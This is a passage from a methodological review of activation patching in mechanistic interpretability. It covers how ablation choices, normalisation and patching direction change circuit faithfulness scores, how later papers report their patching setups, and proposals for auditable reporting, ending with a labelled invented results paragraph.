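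Hanna and colleagues recommend testing faithfulness directly. Their own experiments used a single definition of faithfulness, and they expected mean ablation to give similar results to replacing activations with corrupted ones. Miller and colleagues tested this expectation later in 2024.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and changed only the method of scoring it. Wang and colleagues' score of 87% came from ablating whole heads, using average values, and treating each head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. Miller and colleagues varied all three choices:

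- Ablating the edges outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing average values with values from individual corrupted prompts lowered the score. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions in the circuit, also lowered the score.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name. Edge ablation at specific positions had a median score well over 100%. This result casts some doubt on the original explanation, because that method tests the circuit in the form closest to Wang and colleagues' description.

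Smaller decisions also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and it was higher when the two names appeared in one order than in the other. It was also substantially higher when the researchers calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, instead of dividing one average by another. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The percentage becomes enormous when the full model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero, so these outliers reflect the formula more than the circuit. But scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

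#### A worked example

Changing the replacement value alone can produce such differences, as in a hypothetical model with three components, A, B and C. The model's logit difference is A × B + C, and the proposed circuit contains only A.

| Component | Value on the clean prompt | Value on the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A (in the circuit) | 3 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 |

The full model has a logit difference of 3 × 1 + 1 = 4 on the clean prompt and −3 × 1 − 1 = −4 on the corrupted one. To score the circuit, the researcher keeps A at 3 and replaces B and C:

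| Replacement for B and C | Logit difference | Share of the full model's 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted values | 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 | 50% |
| Averages of the two prompts | 3 × 1 + 0 = 3 | 75% |
| Zeros | 3 × 0 + 0 = 0 | 0% |

B has the same value on both prompts, so resample and mean ablation don't change it, while zero ablation removes it and breaks everything that depends on it. C pushes towards the wrong answer on the corrupted prompt, so resample ablation also lowers the circuit's score by adding that push, which mean ablation doesn't add.

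Miller and colleagues found a real case of the first kind in one of the Tracr models that had given ACDC trouble. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. Its attention head uses information about token positions that arrives along an edge from the input. That information is the same for every text of a given length, so resample ablation doesn't change it and a search can discard the edge. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, which is right only for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues changed the correct circuit to suit resample ablation, ACDC and two other search methods recovered the circuits of both Tracr models perfectly.

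They conclude that researchers must choose both a set of prompts and an ablation to define a circuit. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include everything the indirect-object task needs, including the components that make the model produce a name. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name is needed, so the circuit only has to include the components that choose between the two names.

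#### What counts as zero

Two papers can also report different scores for the same ablation because they normalise differently. Miller and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Hanna and colleagues first subtracted the logit difference on corrupted prompts from both, as Zhang and Nanda had done for single patches. In the invented model, the circuit with corrupted values scores 2 / 4 = 50% by the first method and (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75% by the second.

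The choice of formula matters most when the corrupted prompts have a definite wrong answer. In Hanna and colleagues' task about capitals, GPT-2 small's logit difference was 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones, so a circuit with a logit difference of 0, favoring neither country, would still score 52%. A circuit at their 85% threshold would have a logit difference of about 4.19, only 69% of the model's. On their indirect-object prompts, the corrupted logit difference was 0.03, so the two formulas give almost the same score. Readers therefore can't safely compare scores between the two tasks.

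Later work has reported scores even further from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) searched for circuits of interpretable features that process two kinds of temporarily ambiguous sentence. In the small model Pythia-70M, the circuit for one kind had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's. In Google's Gemma, the two circuits scored 0.07 and 0.23. Adding more features brought the scores slowly but not steadily towards 1, and could also make the match worse.

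### Scores that favour the worse circuit

An unstable score could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by its KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, then measured its behaviour on 100 other prompts, usually as the share on which it gave the same answer as the full model. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score agrees with the model less often.

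They used four tasks with circuits from published studies and ten from InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues' (2024) collection of partly synthetic models with known mechanisms. Before running any search, they tested the scoring separately. They made variants of each known circuit by swapping some of its parts for parts outside it, and compared the variants with one another. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs for the four published circuits.

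| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

The higher rates under mean and zero ablation are partly due to the study's design. The researchers always measured behaviour with resample ablation, so a faithfulness score that uses another ablation is more likely to mismatch the measured behaviour. The resample column is the fairest test, and its errors are fewer and smaller. In its misranked pairs, the circuit favoured by the score agreed with the model 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit. That column still has 333 misranked pairs across the four tasks with a gap of at least 5 points.

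Misranking was more common among circuits from actual searches. Resample ablation misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to keep, depending on the method. A better search can't fix this, because it may find the better circuit and then discard it because of its score.

Zhang and Wang report that Shi and colleagues turned faithfulness and minimality into formal tests, and that Méloux and colleagues found attribution patching to be unstable when the prompts or its settings change. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), which compares methods for locating behaviour inside a model, as InterpBench does.

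Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the altered state of the model during the test, when the parts of a circuit no longer receive their normal inputs. A circuit can score well because it still works with the replacement values rather than because it contains the right mechanism. When the team restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 misranked pairs switched to the correct order. They had chosen pairs with persistent errors, so the result shows that the altered state can cause misranking but not how often it does. Their measure of behaviour also comes from circuits running in an altered state, so it can't show directly which of two circuits the intact model uses.

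## How papers report patching results after the audits

Reporting has changed unevenly since the audits of 2023 and 2024. The evidence for this comes from examples, and there seems to be no published count of how many papers use each corruption, metric or patching direction. Among the papers compared below, later ones more often scale their effects and report the patching direction. Matched prompts and logit differences are also common, but both are older than the audits, and few papers cite an audit as the reason for a choice.

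In April 2023, five months before the first audit, Conmy and colleagues noted that projects differed in whether they replaced activations with zeros, dataset averages or values from other inputs. There was no standard practice yet, so later papers could only converge on one.

### Twelve papers compared

The five earlier papers in this comparison are influential studies whose tasks or methods later researchers re-examined. The seven later papers came from searches for recent work that uses patching. The twelve are not a random sample, and only one of the later papers dates from before 2026, so they can't show how common a practice is or when it spread.

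The later papers have very different aims. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes using circuits to look for a model's weaknesses. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) repeats the indirect-object experiment as one stage of a longer procedure for analysing features. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models that take both sound and text tend to follow the text when the two conflict. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a comment or function name contradicts the code around it. The other two are Park and Jo's study of diffusion models and Vaidyanathan and colleagues' study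 of interactions.

| Paper | Corrupted input | Metric | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, 2020 | One word changed, such as "nurse" to "man" | Ratio of two probabilities | Noising |
| Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Gaussian noise on the subject | Probability of the right answer | Denoising |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Three unrelated names | Logit difference | Noising |
| Greater-than study, 2023 | Start year changed to end in "01" | Probability of later years minus that of earlier ones | Noising |
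| Arithmetic study, 2023 | Same kind of sum with other numbers | Relative change in probability | Either label fits, as both prompts are ordinary sums |
| *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities*, 2024 | A corrupted prompt | Logit difference, given as an example | Noising |
| Munigety, 2026 | Same sentence with other names | Logit difference | Denoising |
| Cho and colleagues, 2026 | One fact changed, such as "closed" to "open" | Logit difference | Noising, when testing circuits |
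| Park and Jo, 2026 | Gaussian noise on the subject | Probability of the right answer | Denoising |
| Nadaf, 2026 | The less preferred of two answers | Reward score | Both, with zero ablation as an option |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2026 | Three unrelated names, among others | Logit difference | Both |
| Abdelsalam and colleagues, 2026 | One or two small edits with the same number of tokens | Difference between the logits of two outputs | Both |

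The way papers corrupt inputs changed least after the audits. Four of the five earlier papers already replaced words with other words, and only Meng and colleagues used noise. The audits may have helped make word replacement the usual practice, but they didn't introduce it.

Five of the seven later papers used the logit difference, compared with one of the five earlier ones. The way researchers scaled effects also changed. Vig and colleagues and the arithmetic study divided effects by a starting value, and Meng and colleagues reported plain differences in probability. Munigety, Park and Jo, and Abdelsalam and colleagues all divided effects by the gap between the two unpatched runs.

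The clearest change is in the direction of patching. Three of the seven later papers patch in both directions or allow for it, and the terms "noising" and "denoising" have become standard. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for instance, presents them in an appendix as the two main forms of patching and explains that noising tests whether a component is necessary. The default may also have changed. Heimersheim and Janiak described denoising as the common choice in 2023, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues called noising the default in 2026. Neither claim is based on a count of papers, and the second cites work on automated circuit search, where noising is usual.

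Readers need to know whether a result came from noising or denoising, even for some of the oldest tasks. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by each method, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.603 on the gender-bias task and 0.513 on the greater-than task. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation on greater-than fell to 0.10.

The number of prompts per paper shows no trend. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts, and Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs. In later papers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs, Abdelsalam and colleagues used 45 sets of three programs, and Munigety used 30 pairs.

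### Reasons the papers give

A paper's methods can match an audit's advice even if the audit didn't influence them. The table below covers the five later papers that explain their choices most fully.

| Paper | Reason for the choices | Work cited for them | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelsalam and colleagues | Equal token counts keep later positions aligned | Zhang and Nanda; Wang and colleagues | Significance tests, corrected for multiple comparisons |
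| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Unrelated names expose heads that detect repetition | Wang and colleagues | 95% confidence intervals |
| Munigety | Only the identity of the names differs | Wang and colleagues | Single values |
| Cho and colleagues | Gradient estimates save computation | Hanna and colleagues, among others | Single values |
| Park and Jo | Single layers have small effects, and the gap to restore varies between models | Meng and colleagues | Single values |

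The paper by Abdelsalam and colleagues is the clearest case of direct influence from the audits. It cites Zhang and Nanda's finding that results depend on the metric, and Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that a patching result is evidence about one particular setup. It also cites Zhang and Nanda for its recovery score, but together with Wang and colleagues, who had used the logit difference before the audit.

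They went further than the audits in checking that score. A small gap between the unpatched runs can make a trivial change look large, so they repeated the analysis without pairs whose gap was below 0.1 logits, and also tried cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.25. They patched in both directions and found similar patterns.

Although the study was carefully designed, its highest recovery scores mean little because the design nearly guarantees them. Median recovery was 1.01 at the edited words in early layers and 1.00 at the last position in late layers. At the start of the network, the two prompts differ only at the edited words, and at the end, only the last position affects the answer. A few tokens in between gave a more informative result. Their median recovery was 0.52, usually peaking around layers 10 and 11. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted a token only if its recovery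 reached 0.3, and then took its best layer.

Munigety's paper shows how following custom can go wrong. It uses the logit difference from Wang and colleagues and reports that patching recovers their circuit, but it names only four of the circuit's 26 heads: three Name Movers and head 10.7. The prompts in each pair differ only in their names. In the 2023 audit, patching with such pairs had also failed to reveal the S-Inhibition Heads. The paper also calls 10.7 a backup head, although Wang and colleagues classed it as a Negative Name Mover. The experiment does usefully repeat the test on reworded prompts, where head 9.9 restored 0.96 of the gap, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts.

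Some researchers depart from the audits' advice for good reasons. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studies how a user's suggestion changes a model's reasoning over a long response. Adding a suggestion makes one prompt longer than the other, so their tokens can't line up. No single pair of words captures the effect, so a logit difference would miss most of it. Instead, the paper keeps the response fixed, compares the model's predictions at every position under the two prompts, and measures how much of the KL divergence between them an intervention removes.

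### Software, teaching and benchmarks

Shared software could explain much of the convergence, even if no one had read the audits. Munigety uses TransformerLens, a library that makes it easy to save and overwrite activations. Abdelsalam and colleagues use it too, and Cho and colleagues adapted it for audio. Neel Nanda co-wrote both audits and the library, which dates from 2022, so the library's influence is hard to separate from that of the audits.

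Software can also make researchers state a choice they might otherwise leave out. In Nadaf's library, the user selects noising, denoising or zero ablation by name. Another module builds on the work of Grant and colleagues by flagging patches that push an activation far outside its usual range. It labels these patches harmless if their effect is small and suspect if it is large. This rule is rough, since a large effect can be genuine, but it introduces users to a recent criticism of patching that they may never have read.

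Users of the library still have to choose the prompts themselves. A preferred answer and a less preferred one may differ in length, tone and accuracy at once. Patching between them can show that a component affects the reward, but not which of these differences it responds to.

Teaching material also spreads habits, both good and bad. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a browser tool that lets beginners patch by dragging an activation from one prompt to another. Their main example pairs the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, as Zhang and Nanda's did, and they interpret a successful patch as evidence of sufficiency. But they also say that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere. The audits don't support this, because the patched activation may carry the information but affect the output only in combination with another input that is still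 corrupted.

Benchmarks standardise prompts and scoring for all entrants. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has a public leaderboard and requires a model to perform well on both the original prompts and their altered versions. But benchmarks can also hide the difference between noising and denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of the 129 Tracr models in the InterpBench collection, the interaction effect was practically zero for every component and input pair. Noising and denoising give the same answer in such models, so researchers who test a method only on them have little reason to report which one they used.

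Matched prompts can also come from the research question. Cho and colleagues study conflicts between sound and text, and Abdelsalam and colleagues study conflicts between comments and code, so both teams needed two versions of each input before they patched anything.

### Noise, layer windows and zeros

Park and Jo still used Gaussian noise in 2026, explaining that they followed the procedure of Meng and colleagues. They cite neither audit and don't discuss token replacement.

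They do explain that they restore ten layers at a time because restoring a single MLP or attention layer has little effect. Meng and colleagues gave the same reason, but their window covered about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Ten layers make up 31% of a 32-layer model and 36% of a 28-layer one, so copying the number made the new maps coarser than the old ones.

Park and Jo improved on the original in other ways. They scaled each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, because that gap varies widely between models. They also repeated their analysis on the two diffusion models with two methods that use no noise. One multiplies each MLP output by the gradient of the answer's log probability, and the other knocks out MLP layers. Both pointed to the early and middle layers at the last subject token, so that result probably isn't just an artifact of the noise.

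Park and Jo's comparison of strength depends more on noise. At the site, the peak was lower in the diffusion models than in the matching ordinary models, even for facts that both recalled with similar confidence. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's. They conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. The noise might also damage one kind of model more than the other, and a comparison using token replacement would help settle this.

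Some papers also still use zero ablation. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) copies activations from a reference input, then sets them to zero to measure how much the model depends on them. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, patches between clean and corrupted inputs, and also sets everything outside a proposed circuit to zero to test whether the circuit is sufficient. Zeros can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied, so a circuit that fails the sufficiency test may still be the right one.

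### Confidence intervals

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that researchers usually summarise interventions with a single number. That number can be misleading if they watch the results as they arrive, stop when the score looks good, or concentrate on inputs where they expect failures. Asiaee proposes confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers check them, and a correction for choosing some inputs more often than others. On circuits for the indirect-object task, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

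Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating every head in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, with a 95% interval of ±0.15 from 1,000 prompt pairs. With the same spread and only 30 pairs, the interval would be about ±0.87. A single head's effect could vary less across prompts, but readers can't tell if a paper reports only one value. Even a narrow interval applies only to prompts of the same kind as those tested.

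### What happened to group knockouts

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by knocking out all three Name Movers together and repeating their search. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that this approach "does not scale and is no longer standard practice". They don't support this with a count, but elsewhere in the paper they list combinatorial knockouts among operations "in common practice".

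Removing large sets of components is still routine, because every faithfulness test does it. Cho and colleagues removed whole circuits from the audio model Qwen2-Audio. When the text and the audio disagreed about an adjective, the intact model followed the audio 33% of the time. That share rose to 82% without the text circuit, fell to 13% without the audio circuit, and was 45% without either. Munigety removed 15 features at once from GPT-2 small, and the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly, although removing a single feature had lowered the logit difference by 0.7.

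Researchers probably now search less often the way Wang and colleagues did, by forming hypotheses about what each head does and then removing groups of heads with the same role. Blind search can't replace this method because there are too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, while the seven classes of heads in the indirect-object circuit form only 21 pairs.

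Skipping this search can hide backup mechanisms. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. A researcher who kept only the top heads from a noising sweep could miss most of them. Patching in both directions would reveal the discrepancy, but only removing heads together can show which heads compensate for which others.

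### Counts and replications

Two studies from 2026 used counts to measure something close to reporting practice. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. They list three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

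Lin and Liu first examined ten papers. None had a section on the assumptions behind causal claims, although six discussed them in part. Two coders then assessed 30 papers. By the stricter of two rules, 19 of the 30 used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it. Patching papers did this least often, in two of seven cases, while all six papers on sparse autoencoders did it. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on the failures of patching had made researchers who use it more careful.

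This evidence is weak. Lin and Liu picked the first ten papers by hand, and the coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen an assumptions section in the main text. They agreed little on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the judgements are also doubtful. The first audit records no test in Wang and colleagues' paper that could have counted against its claims, but the paper reported completeness tests that its circuit partly failed.

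*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In a common example, researchers called a set of components "the" circuit when their patching experiment had shown only that changing those components changed the output. The method assigns a strength to verbs such as "encodes", so it may count conventional wording as an overclaim. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

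Some papers also argue that patching doesn't provide the kind of evidence needed to show that a component is necessary on a particular prompt. In a neural network, though, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the component. It is much harder to rule out every other explanation of the result.

Replication studies are just as indirect. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tests an automated system that reruns interpretability experiments. In one case, a research agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms, but three reruns all gave 0.72, even though the circuits overlapped. Stating the metric may therefore not be enough to make a number reproducible. *Mechanist* (2026) compared three AI systems by having them reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers. Neither study tested whether a set of published patching results still holds when the corruption,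 metric or direction changes. The closest work is still Zhang and Nanda's audit and the re-scoring of circuits by Miller and colleagues.

### A call for shared guidelines

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., June 2026) argues that the field still has no standard way to check its experiments. It begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of how small networks learn the multiplication rules of mathematical groups. A third study found that both explanations were partly right, but that differences in method had made the two studies impossible to compare.

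Lan and colleagues credit tutorials and courses such as ARENA with teaching people how to run experiments, but they see no agreed procedure for checking an experiment afterwards or recording how its methods compare with those of other studies. Much of this knowledge is in forum comments and chat servers, where newcomers rarely find it. For example, they cite Variengien's comment that causal scrubbing scored the indirect-object circuit much lower than its paper had. Researchers also gain little prestige from checking a small part of someone else's work.

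Their remedy is an online platform where researchers can post replications and negative results, debate proposed guidelines, and trace each claim back to its evidence. They point to biology, whose MIAME standard lists the minimum a paper must report about a microarray experiment. They have not yet built a community of users, and their guideline for patching is still general: use several prompt distributions and track how the outcome varies. They accept that passing a checklist could create a false sense of rigour, and want guidelines to set only minimum requirements.

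### A model results paragraph

Most of what the audits recommend fits in one paragraph. The example below reports an invented experiment on an invented model with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

> In this invented example, the sweep covered all 384 attention heads, using prompts such as "The capital of France is" paired with "The capital of Italy is". The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens, and the model answers both correctly. The heads were chosen using 200 pairs, and all figures come from 300 others. The metric is the logit of the clean prompt's capital minus that of the other capital, which averaged 4.0 in the clean run and −3.6 in the corrupted run. Denoising head 15.4 at the last position raised the metric by 3.0 ± 0.3, or 39% of the gap between the runs, and noising the head lowered it by 1.9 ± 0.2, or 25%. The interaction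 is −1.1 ± 0.2, so the head matters less when the rest of the model is in its clean state. Denoising also raised the log probability of the right capital by 2.1 ± 0.2, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to do. When the corrupted prompt kept the country but asked for its currency, denoising the head had an effect of only 0.2 ± 0.2, so the head seems to respond mainly to the country. Noising heads 15.4, 16.2 and 17.9 together lowered the metric by 3.4 ± 0.3, while their separate effects add up to 2.6, which suggests that they partly compensate for one another. These results apply to one sentence template, and the sweep could have missed heads that behave the same way for both countries.
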